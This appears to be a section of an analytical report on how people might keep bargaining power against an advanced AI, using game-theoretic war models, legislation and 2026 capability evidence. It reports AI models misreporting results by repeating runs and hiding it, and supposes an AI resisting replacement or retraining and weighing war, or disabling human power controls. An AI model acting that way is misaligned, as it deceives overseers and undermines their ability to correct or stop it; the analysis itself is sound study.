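The proposal covers only AI of "moderate power", which is roughly human-level, with wide margins on either side. Such an AI might defeat people but would run some risk in trying. Salib and Goldstein exclude "high power" systems, which would be the hardest to bargain with because they could easily destroy people and would gain nothing by trading with them. Giving these systems rights would make no difference, they write, because "We are dead either way." They expect that a system would need extraordinary abilities to become this powerful, since people could destroy resources even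 while losing a war.

Mohseni replies that contract and property rights support trade only while trading is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. The gains from trade shrink to nothing as the AI stops depending on people. For the law to protect people after that, something would have to enforce it. The enforcer could be another AI, in which case people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. It could also be a constraint built into the AI itself, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment. Either way, legal protection would still depend on aligning whatever enforces it.

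Mohseni makes the same reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a law that everyone accepts matters more than shared values. In Hanson's view, people could live on income from their property, much as retired people do now, as long as AI systems respected human ownership. The systems might do so because they relied on the same law in dealing with one another.

Salib and Goldstein's examples suggest that a weak group can count on such a law when the government gains more from trading with the group than from taking its property. Foreign companies and non-citizens generally keep their property even though they can't vote, because a government that took too much from them would lose the benefits of dealing with them. But Edward I of England expelled the country's Jews when his loans from them came due, so a legal system can protect property in general and still fail a particular group.

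### Commitments that people can't match

AI systems may also be better than people at binding themselves. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's model of bargaining between AIs, each agent can commit to a program whose demands depend on the other agent's program. In one example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in. Otherwise, she insists on at least half and fights if they disagree.

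The model suggests a danger for people, although it does not include them. A government that would accept anything better than its fallback is in Bob's position. If an AI could predict this from the government's laws and past decisions, and could commit to its own demand, it might offer little more than 20. The government would find it much harder to predict the AI.

Institutions can make it harder for a government to give in. A constitution might require a two-thirds vote before officials could transfer certain land or energy supplies to AI, so that negotiators could not agree to a transfer under pressure. The AI could respond by trying to persuade the voters or by committing to its demands first. The Center notes that an agent can sometimes protect itself by making sure it cannot learn of the other's commitment, since a commitment is meant to influence someone who knows about it. Democracies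 would struggle to do this because they debate in public.

An AI that could prove it would keep its promises might also be a better partner. Mohseni recommends that people, while they still have leverage, build devices that bind AI to future terms, because the terms of a later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

### How quickly can institutions act?

American voters showed in 2026 that ordinary people can hinder the AI industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centers on ballots in 10 states on November 3. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026).

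These votes met most of the requirements for a believable threat. Local governments had legal power over construction, and voters who worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution would rather refuse a data center than accept one. But a developer can look for another town, and a ban on new construction leaves existing data centers running. The votes could give people more leverage over AI as a whole only if enough places coordinated their demands.

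Congress could set rules for the whole country, but it moves more slowly. House members proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents. By September 17, eleven AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

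*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on December 4. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. None had become law.

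Most of the draft SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if it had become law on December 4, 2026, they would not have begun until June 2028. At the rate of progress that Mozilla reports for closed models, the length of the tasks AI can handle would grow almost tenfold in those 18 months.

The White House has acted faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But the next administration can often cancel an executive order quickly, so it is a weaker commitment than a law. The slowness of changing a law can even help a government in bargaining, because it prevents the government from giving in overnight.

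Governments can avoid some of the delay by passing a law before they need it. The SAFE AI Act would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Officials could then act without waiting for Congress. They might still hesitate if hospitals, banks and the army relied on the model, because stopping it could do more immediate harm than leaving it on.

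## Is AI improving too fast for human adaptation to matter?

Passing laws, learning skills and building spare power stations take years, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. People can get a tolerable deal without matching AI, but only if they keep enough leverage. A small extension of Mohseni's model shows how quickly they would have to improve to keep it.

### How fast would people have to improve?

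Once an uncaring AI can produce everything without people (θ = 1), the model's condition for a tolerable deal reduces to γ > 1/s. Here γ is the fraction of the AI's output that people could destroy, and 1/s is the share of resources they need. The calculation below extends the model by letting these quantities grow, and is not in Mohseni's paper.

Suppose that people can destroy an absolute amount of output, g. Since γ is a fraction of the AI's full output κ, it equals g/κ, and the condition becomes

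s × g > κ

For humans to keep their bargaining power, their productivity multiplied by their capacity to inflict costs has to stay above AI capability. In the long run, this product must grow at least as fast as AI capability does.

With s = 10 and γ = 0.5 at the start, s × g is five times κ. If s grows by 7% a year and g by 10%, their product grows by 17.7%. The condition then fails after about 3 years if κ doubles every year, and after about 9 if κ doubles every two years. If κ grows by only 10% a year, the human margin widens and the condition never fails.

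The table shows how many years the condition would last at other rates.

| Growth of AI capability | No adaptation | s grows 7%, g grows 10% | s grows 14%, g grows 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Doubles every year | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 4.6 | 8.8 | 48 |
| Grows 10% a year | 17 | Never fails | Never fails |

In the first row, people would gain only about ten weeks by doubling both of their growth rates. When κ doubles every two years, the same change gains them 40 years, because their improvement then almost keeps pace with the AI's. Slowing AI down therefore makes adaptation more valuable.

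The growth rates are invented, and 7% may be too low for s, which includes whatever people gain from the AI's own inventions. If κ doubled every year and s every two years, the condition would hold for 6.4 years instead of 3. But the AI could also work on its defenses, and if that shrank g by 10% a year, the condition would fail after 2.2 years.

The assumption that g is an absolute amount matters more. It fits a stock of weapons, which can destroy the same amount however much the AI has to lose. But if people controlled the electricity for half of the AI's data centers, they could stop half of its output, however large that output became. As long as they could keep the AI from building its own generators, γ would stay at 0.5 and they would need only s > 2, however κ changed.

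Any lasting AI dependence on people would also help them. If AI still needed people for a twentieth of its output, a tolerable deal would be possible once s passed 20, even if people could destroy nothing. Whether they got that deal would still depend on the AI's bargaining weight.

### Can AI speed up its own progress?

People pass on skills slowly. A surgeon may train for more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. But a developer can copy a trained AI onto every available computer that can run it, and use what it learns from one copy to improve all of them. The copies can also work faster than people and without rest.

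AI can also help build its successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, capability could quickly rise far past the human level, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops that could drive one. AI could write better software for existing chips, design better chips, or help produce more of them.

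The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories. Chip production is slower, since someone has to build the factories and supply them with machines and materials. It also involves many more companies and workers, so people would probably keep some leverage for longer if AI progress depended on it.

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each improvement adds research capacity but also uses up one of the easier ideas. If the first doubling of capability takes a year and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, capability grows 128-fold in about four years. If each later doubling instead takes 25% more time, capability grows only eightfold over the same period. In the accelerating case, people who improved at any steady rate would eventually fall behind.

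The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built a detailed model of the software loop. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives when the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. From then on, the AI's better judgment about which ideas to try speeds up research further.

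The group originally estimated when the first milestone would be reached by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. It has since added other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, estimating how long the extra speed takes to double. If AI now makes engineers twice as fast, one doubling would make them three times as fast, and two would make them five times as fast.

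Such models can be very sensitive to their assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether the length of tasks that AI can handle grows faster than exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, avoids that setting in its own model.

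### Computing power, experiments and deployment

Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no new computers, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

How much extra research labor would speed up progress depends on whether thinking can replace testing. In one standard model, research labor and computing power are equally important and each can partly replace the other. A hundred times as much labor then makes research ten times as fast, even with the same computers. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the computers are already fully used, extra labor adds nothing. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that both sides of this debate rely on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would best improve the evidence.

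AI also faces limits outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects the world only when someone deploys it. An AI that designs a better drug or mining robot still needs trials, factories and customers. Slow deployment would limit what AI can produce and keep it dependent on the people who run those factories. An AI with its own goals would be less likely than a hospital to follow safety rules, but it would still have to build physical equipment.

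These limits also apply to human adaptation. Companies and governments adopt new tools slowly, and people who hope to use AI to strengthen power grids or retrain engineers would face many of the same delays.

### Evidence from 2026

AI test scores rose very quickly in 2026. In *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March, players must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. At release, people could solve every environment, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his post that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

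A result from December bears more directly on human threats. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had the design reviewed for security and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

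The institute had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-guarded power station would be harder to attack. Even so, if people planned to use networked controls to cut off electricity to an AI with these skills, it might disable the controls first, which would reduce g. People could use similar models to find and fix weaknesses before that happened.

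Evidence about self-improvement comes mainly from Anthropic. In 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

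The doubling is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Most of the tasks also had clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team considered most informative.

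In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Some of that progress comes from training with more computing power. If that part hasn't sped up, better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labor must be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

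If Cotra is right, even severe bottlenecks won't stop AI progress from accelerating, because AI made researchers ten times as fast and this still doubled the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first quarter, so a trend over a few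 months is weak evidence of when people would become unnecessary.

AI does much worse when it has to complete a research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a better training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement.

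Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then omitting or playing down the repetition in their reports. Anyone using such an AI would have to check all its work, which would cancel some of the time saved. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method came closer to matching it but still fell short. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast.

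*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports a similar weakness. AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the people who originally worked on those questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this problem because they use narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

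These findings are compatible with METR's. AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Anthropic would then still need its researchers, and θ could stay well below 1 while AI progress sped up. The researchers would keep their bargaining power until AI could choose good questions and judge its own results.

Forecasters disagree about when AI will match or outperform skilled professionals. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. METR's simpler model, from February, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming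 this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions, since an AI could excel at AI research before it excelled at every kind of office work. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn results. But the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been unstable. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group then moved its forecasts for AI researchers earlier again in response to METR's assessment.

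The AI 2027 scenario's record so far is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed the scenario predicted, a figure the pair later revised to 75%. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

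If AI research no longer needs people by the end of 2027, people will have to bargain mostly with the skills, laws and equipment they already have. If that happens in the late 2040s instead, even slow genetic enhancement might add a little to their bargaining power.

### Why benchmark scores don't measure κ

The growth of a benchmark can't be put into the condition s × g > κ, because κ is output per unit of resources, and no benchmark measures that.

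A percentage score is especially unsuitable for measuring how much more an AI could produce. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose more than a hundredfold between March and November, which doesn't mean that AI could produce a hundred times as much, and a score can't rise past 100% even if the AI could produce more. The test setup also affects scores. It accounted for the 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, with no change in the model.

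METR times how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This measure has no upper limit. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. But an AI that moves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks doesn't necessarily produce ten times as much. It might produce only slightly more if few valuable tasks take that long, or far more if one long task had been holding up everything else.

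Scores can also rise because developers spend more on computing. A model that solves twice as many problems with ten times the resources is more capable in the ordinary sense, but it solves fewer problems per unit of resources.

Models also seem less capable on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led its general index of AI capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming harder as models improve.

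Economic output might be a better guide to κ, because it includes the delays in turning ideas into goods. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year automation scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year. If κ grew at that rate in the original example, s × g would grow almost as fast. The human margin would then last more than 600 years, compared with nine months if κ grew tenfold a year, like task length.

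Economic output can also mislead, because it might jump only when robots take over the last essential job. People who watched only economic statistics might see little reason to protect their leverage until it was nearly gone. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring both what AI can do and how much of its supply of labor, chips and power still requires people.

### A country that caught up

Societies have sometimes strengthened a weak bargaining position by learning from more powerful societies. Japan is one example. In 1858, under threat from Western navies, it signed treaties that let foreigners in its ports answer to their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. The treaties also limited Japan's power to set tariffs, and an agreement in 1866 reduced most import duties to about 5%.

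The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, wanted to revise these terms. It sent senior officials to America and Europe from 1871 to 1873, but they couldn't persuade the Western powers to renegotiate. Japan then spent two decades strengthening its bargaining position. It hired foreign engineers, lawyers and teachers, sent students abroad, and replaced the foreigners as Japanese experts became available. It built a modern army and navy, adopted Western-style legal codes and introduced a constitution.

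Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its separate courts in Japan, and the change took effect in 1899. In return, British subjects gained the right to live and trade in the interior. Britain also had an interest in a strong Japan that could help contain Russia. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, 53 years after signing the original treaties.

Japan got better terms without matching Britain. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's output per person was about 23% of Britain's in 1870 and only 28% in 1913. This supports the idea that a weaker party can gain from adaptation while a large gap remains. Japan had become a useful partner and a dangerous enemy, which in Mohseni's terms increased both sources of its leverage.

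Japan's experience with Britain differs most from the AI case in how fast the stronger side improved. Britain's output per person grew by about 1% a year between 1870 and 1913, so a shipyard or legal code that Japan copied was still useful ten years later. If British power had doubled every year from 1858 to 1894, it would have grown by a factor of about 69 billion, and hiring engineers would have made little difference.

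Japan also learned from people who were no better at learning than the Japanese. An engineer from Tokyo could study in Glasgow, become as good as a Scottish engineer, and then train others at home. People can learn a lot from AI, but studying won't let them think as fast as it does or copy themselves. They can instead copy the AI by downloading open-weight models, but they would then depend on those models continuing to act in their interests.

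Rivalry among the Western powers helped Japan. It could buy ships from one country and legal advice from another, so no single government could stop it from learning. Competing AI companies, or AI systems with different goals, might similarly sell people the tools they need to become more independent, unless the sellers coordinated.

Britain could also concede without giving up much, since it kept its empire and its trade and gained access to new markets. An AI that still needed people might also lose little by agreeing to a fairer deal, but one that needed nothing from them would have no similar reason to agree.

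Japan was unusually successful. Chinese officials also bought Western weapons and built modern arsenals and shipyards from the 1860s, but Britain and the United States didn't give up their separate courts in China until 1943.

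## Would a shifting balance of power let either side keep a bargain?

The speed of AI progress affects both how good a deal people can get and whether the deal would last. Suppose people and an AI of about equal strength agree to share resources evenly. If the AI is far stronger a year later, it can demand new terms. People who expect this may prefer to fight while they still have a good chance of winning. Adaptation could remove that temptation by keeping people stronger for longer. But if people gained strength too quickly, the AI might choose to fight early for the same reason.

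### Why war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose people and an AI dispute a prize worth 1. War here means any attempt to settle the dispute by force, such as shutting the AI down for good. People would win a war with probability 0.65, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. People can then expect 0.585 from fighting, and the AI 0.315. Any peaceful division that gives people between 0.585 and 0.685, and the AI the rest, is better for both.

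Many familiar explanations of war overlook deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Historians often say a declining power attacks because it fears a rising one. Fearon asks why the rising power, which doesn't want a war while it is still weak, can't buy peace with concessions. One possible obstacle is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and reasons to bluff. Another is a commitment problem, in which the sides miss a better deal because one of them can't bind itself to keep it later.

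Fearon also considers whether wars happen because the sides can't divide the prize, but finds this explanation less convincing. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this is another commitment problem. The two sides could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as in a war and none of the damage. They would fight only if they expected the loser to ignore the result.

### An example with two periods

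A power shift is a change over time in what each side could win by fighting. Such a shift can ruin a deal. Suppose the prize is worth 1 now and 1 again later, and a war now would settle who gets it in both periods but destroy a tenth of its value each time. People would have a 0.65 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance of winning one later, because the AI will have improved.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.65 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.17. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole prize now, worth 1. Later, an AI with nearly all the bargaining weight would give them only what they could expect from fighting, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Peace is worth at most 1.09 to people, less than 1.17, so they fight.

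War leaves the AI with 0.63. Both sides would do better than by fighting if people got the whole prize now and a quarter of it later, which would give people 1.25 and the AI 0.75. The AI would promise this, but people have no reason to believe the promise. Once the AI is stronger, it can expect 0.81 from fighting, so it won't settle for 0.75.

Now suppose that adaptation raises the later human chance from 0.1 to 0.2. Peace is then worth up to 1.18, slightly more than war, and the deal holds. In this example, people need a later chance of only about 0.19, which is far from matching the AI.

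The improvement has to last, however, because temporary strength makes an early war more tempting. Suppose new computer defenses raise the human chance of winning to 0.75 now, but the AI will soon find a way around them, so the later chance stays at 0.1. Fighting now is worth 1.35, while peace is still worth only 1.09.

Adaptation that preserves peace benefits the AI more than it benefits people. It raises the human payoff from 1.17 to 1.18 and the AI's from 0.63 to 0.82. People would therefore give up at most 0.01 for it, while the AI would have a good reason to contribute.

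Powell describes a similar problem with the cost of staying strong. In 1953 President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the expense of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. If people had to spend more on defense each year just to keep the same chance against an improving AI, they might also prefer an early fight.

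### How large a shift is too large?

The example assumes that the AI takes everything the two sides save by keeping the peace later. Powell's general condition makes no such assumption. It tests whether any believable deal exists, even one that gives all of the later savings to the declining side. If the AI is the rising side, peace is impossible when

βM_A(next) − M_A(now) > B − M_A(now) − M_H(now)

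Here M_A and M_H are what the AI and people could each secure by fighting, B is the total value of the prize from now on, and β is the value today of one unit in the next period. Peace fails if the improvement in the AI's position (the left side) is larger than what a war now would waste (the right side).

In the original example, with β = 1, the AI's position improves from 0.63 to 0.81. This gain of 0.18 is less than the 0.2 that war would waste, so a believable deal exists in principle. People would get as much as 1.19 if they kept all of the later savings. But they would need at least four fifths of those savings to prefer peace to war, so the AI's bargaining weight could be no higher than 0.2. If people's later chance fell below about 0.08, no believable deal would work, however little bargaining weight the AI had.

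A more destructive war is easier to avoid. If war destroyed a fifth of the prize instead of a tenth, fighting now would be worth 1.04 to people, while peace would be worth 1.08 even if their chance of winning a later war were only 0.1.

### When people are the rising side

The same reasoning applies if people are catching up. Suppose an AI has a 0.9 chance of winning if it attacks now, but expects only a 0.5 chance after people have improved. Its expected payoff from attacking now is 1.62. If it waits and people take all of the later savings, it gets at most 1.45. Even if the AI took all of those savings, it would get only 1.55. People who quickly strengthen themselves to prevent an attack could therefore provoke one.

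If the AI's chance falls only to 0.8, waiting is worth up to 1.72 and the AI has no reason to attack. The table compares the four cases.

| Side in decline | Chance now | Chance later | Fighting now | Best peace if the other side takes the later savings | Best peace if the declining side takes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.65 | 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| People | 0.65 | 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
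| AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.82 |

Genetic enhancement is too slow to cause a shift like the one from 0.9 to 0.5. People could gain strength faster by building a second AI loyal to them, or by learning to inspect and retrain the first. An AI might also expect to lose all its power when its developer replaces it with a newer model.

An AI that expects replacement need not attack, because people could give it a share of the prize early. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.3 now and zero later. It can expect 0.54 from fighting now. If people instead gave it 0.6 of the present prize and kept everything later, they would get 1.4, compared with 1.26 from war. The deal works because the AI receives its share before it loses its power, so it doesn't have to trust a promise about the future. An early transfer can work as long as the AI's present chance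 of winning is below about 0.56. Above that, the AI can expect more from fighting than the whole of the present prize.

### Slow shifts and first strikes

A gradual shift in power is safer only if it eventually stops. Krainin (2015) finds that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, possibly after a delay.

Extending Powell's condition over several periods shows how this can happen. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in every period forever, and each side values the next period at 99% of the present one, so the whole series is worth 100. War would again destroy a tenth. People have a 0.5 chance of winning, so they can expect 45 from fighting. If their chance drops to 0.45 and stays there, the best believable peace is worth about 51 to them. But if it drops by 0.05 in each of the next three periods and then stays at 0.35, the best believable peace is worth only about 43, so they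 fight. The AI can't give people more than the whole prize in any period, so what it gives them in those three periods can't make up for what they permanently lose.

If the decline is far away, both sides do better by sharing the prize peacefully until the decline is about to begin. A long peace between people and a slowly improving AI would therefore be weak evidence that the peace was secure. The AI in the table would also reconsider if it expected its chance to fall below 0.8.

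Surprise attacks also shift power. Powell points out that a side that chooses to talk lets its opponent strike first. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of what the sides are fighting over, and both sides are patient. Peace then fails if a side's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. An AI that could disable power controls within hours might have such an advantage. People might have one too if they could shut down every data center before the AI noticed. Backup controls and spare copies of the AI would make a first strike less decisive, so each side could gain from the other's precautions.

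### Human-level AI

Goldstein applies this theory to AI and expects AI's power to grow in ways that make bargaining hard. More data and computing power improve models fairly predictably, but some abilities appear suddenly. AI may also speed up its own development. A fast shift leaves the declining side little time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an agreement. In the past, sudden shifts in power have often raised the risk of war.

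Some of the most likely disputes would also be about power. An AI might want the right to improve itself, and people might want an off switch. Even a compromise that allowed only limited self-improvement would shift power towards the AI, and one that allowed an off switch would shift it towards people. Whichever side gained power could then use it to reopen the deal.

Goldstein's remedies include limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI from improving AI. He also recommends better measurement of what AI can do, so that the two sides agree more closely about who would win a conflict. But Powell warns that better information doesn't always bring peace. Britain was unsure in the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and it went to war after growing more confident that it could not accept his demands. Accurate tests of AI might similarly convince people that they were about to lose their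 last good chance to stop it.

Leaders may also have private reasons to fight. In another of Powell's models, a faction chooses a war that makes its country poorer because winning would help it stay in power. Goldstein suggests that politicians might blame AI for job losses and start a conflict as a distraction.

Goldstein limits the theory to AI of roughly human power, because a dramatically stronger AI would have no more need to bargain than a person stepping on an anthill. The two-period example supports this limit. If the human chance of winning is already only 0.1, fighting now is worth just 0.18 to people, and they would accept almost any offer instead. Humans are therefore most likely to start a preventive war while they are still strong but expect to become weak.

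### Bargaining over the shift itself

A rising side could reassure its opponent by giving up some of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) proves that in a two-period model with full information, war never happens if the two sides can freely negotiate over the resources that determine who would win. In the example above, the AI could accept limits on its chips that reduced its later chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.8. Peace would then hold without any human adaptation, and the AI would get 0.82 instead of the 0.63 it could expect from war.

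Countries have made bargains like this. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would overtake Britain's, and Japan was expanding its fleet. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of five powers, and the Americans scrapped ships they had already built or begun. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Chadefaux suspects such restraint is more common than the record shows, because a country that expects a buildup to cause trouble may never start one.

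This solution has limits that matter for AI. Countries can scrap ships, but they can't hand over knowledge or experience, and an AI could not easily give up a better algorithm once it had found one. Some capabilities also arrive all at once, such as a country's first nuclear weapon. AI's independence would likewise jump when it learned the last essential job, leaving no halfway point to offer as a compromise.

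Resources can bring income as well as strength. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbors, and an AI that gave up chips would lose output along with power. When the same resource provides both, peace can fail if the two sides value the future differently. The most dangerous combination is a patient declining side and an impatient rising one, because the rising side won't sacrifice anything now to avoid trouble later. A patient AI would bargain harder over how to divide the gains, but it would also be more willing to make early concessions to keep the peace.

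Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), add that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments that states choose to make. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace holds. If a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to reveal its new strength only once its rivals can no longer stop it. The rivals know this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, even if the state isn't arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

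This gives both sides a reason to be open. People would want to see large training runs and new data centers before these changed the balance of power. An AI that feared human plans to retrain it might be less likely to attack if it could see those plans. But openness also makes each side's preparations easier to defeat, so neither would want to reveal everything.

Faster change might also make the two sides try harder to agree. *Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay, accepts that rapid AI progress worsens commitment problems but argues that it also raises the stakes, which increases the pressure to negotiate. That pressure would help only if the two sides could find terms they could enforce.

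### The case for expecting a settlement

Goldstein's paper grew partly out of an online exchange between Wei Dai and Matthew Barnett, who thinks a settlement between people and AI is more likely than war. Barnett accepts that rational parties sometimes fight because they misjudge each other, can't make binding promises or can't divide what they want. But he sees no good reason to expect these obstacles between people and AI.

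A comment beneath *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes a similar case. War is usually costlier and riskier than trade, so well-informed parties who can communicate should prefer to compromise. The commenter adds that differing goals don't change this, since standard economic models treat each person as having separate goals and don't predict constant fighting. An AI planning a takeover would also risk discovery, especially if it needed many allies, whereas it could build wealth legally at much less risk.

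Barnett's argument is persuasive about goods that the sides can't divide, since people and AI could usually trade one resource for another. It is weaker on information, because some of the demonstrations an AI could use to prove its strength would do real damage or give away an advantage. It is weakest on promises, because an AI that keeps improving will find it easier each year to break its word.

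The general record still favors Barnett to some extent, since most disputes don't end in war. Powell's condition requires a power shift larger than everything a war would destroy, and a war between people and AI could destroy far more than a tenth of what they were fighting over. If it would destroy half, people in the original example could expect only 0.65 from fighting now, so they would be better off at peace even if they didn't believe the other side's promise.

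However, a settlement can hold and still be bad for people. In the peaceful version of the example, they get the whole prize now but only 0.18 of it later. The arrangement is tolerable over time only if they invest part of what they get early in things that last, such as power stations they can run themselves.

### When would people stop AI progress?

Instead of going to war, people might be able to halt AI progress and keep the present deal. Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first, people can stop the AI from becoming more capable and independent, and both sides keep what they have. Otherwise, people bargain again in the second period with a stronger AI.

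In the earlier example with a total of 100, equal bargaining weights give people 35 and the AI 65. Further progress would raise the total to 150 and the AI's weight to 0.9, leaving people with 28 and the AI with 122. People would therefore rather halt progress and keep 35, even though this gives up 50 of extra output, and that preference makes their threat to halt believable.

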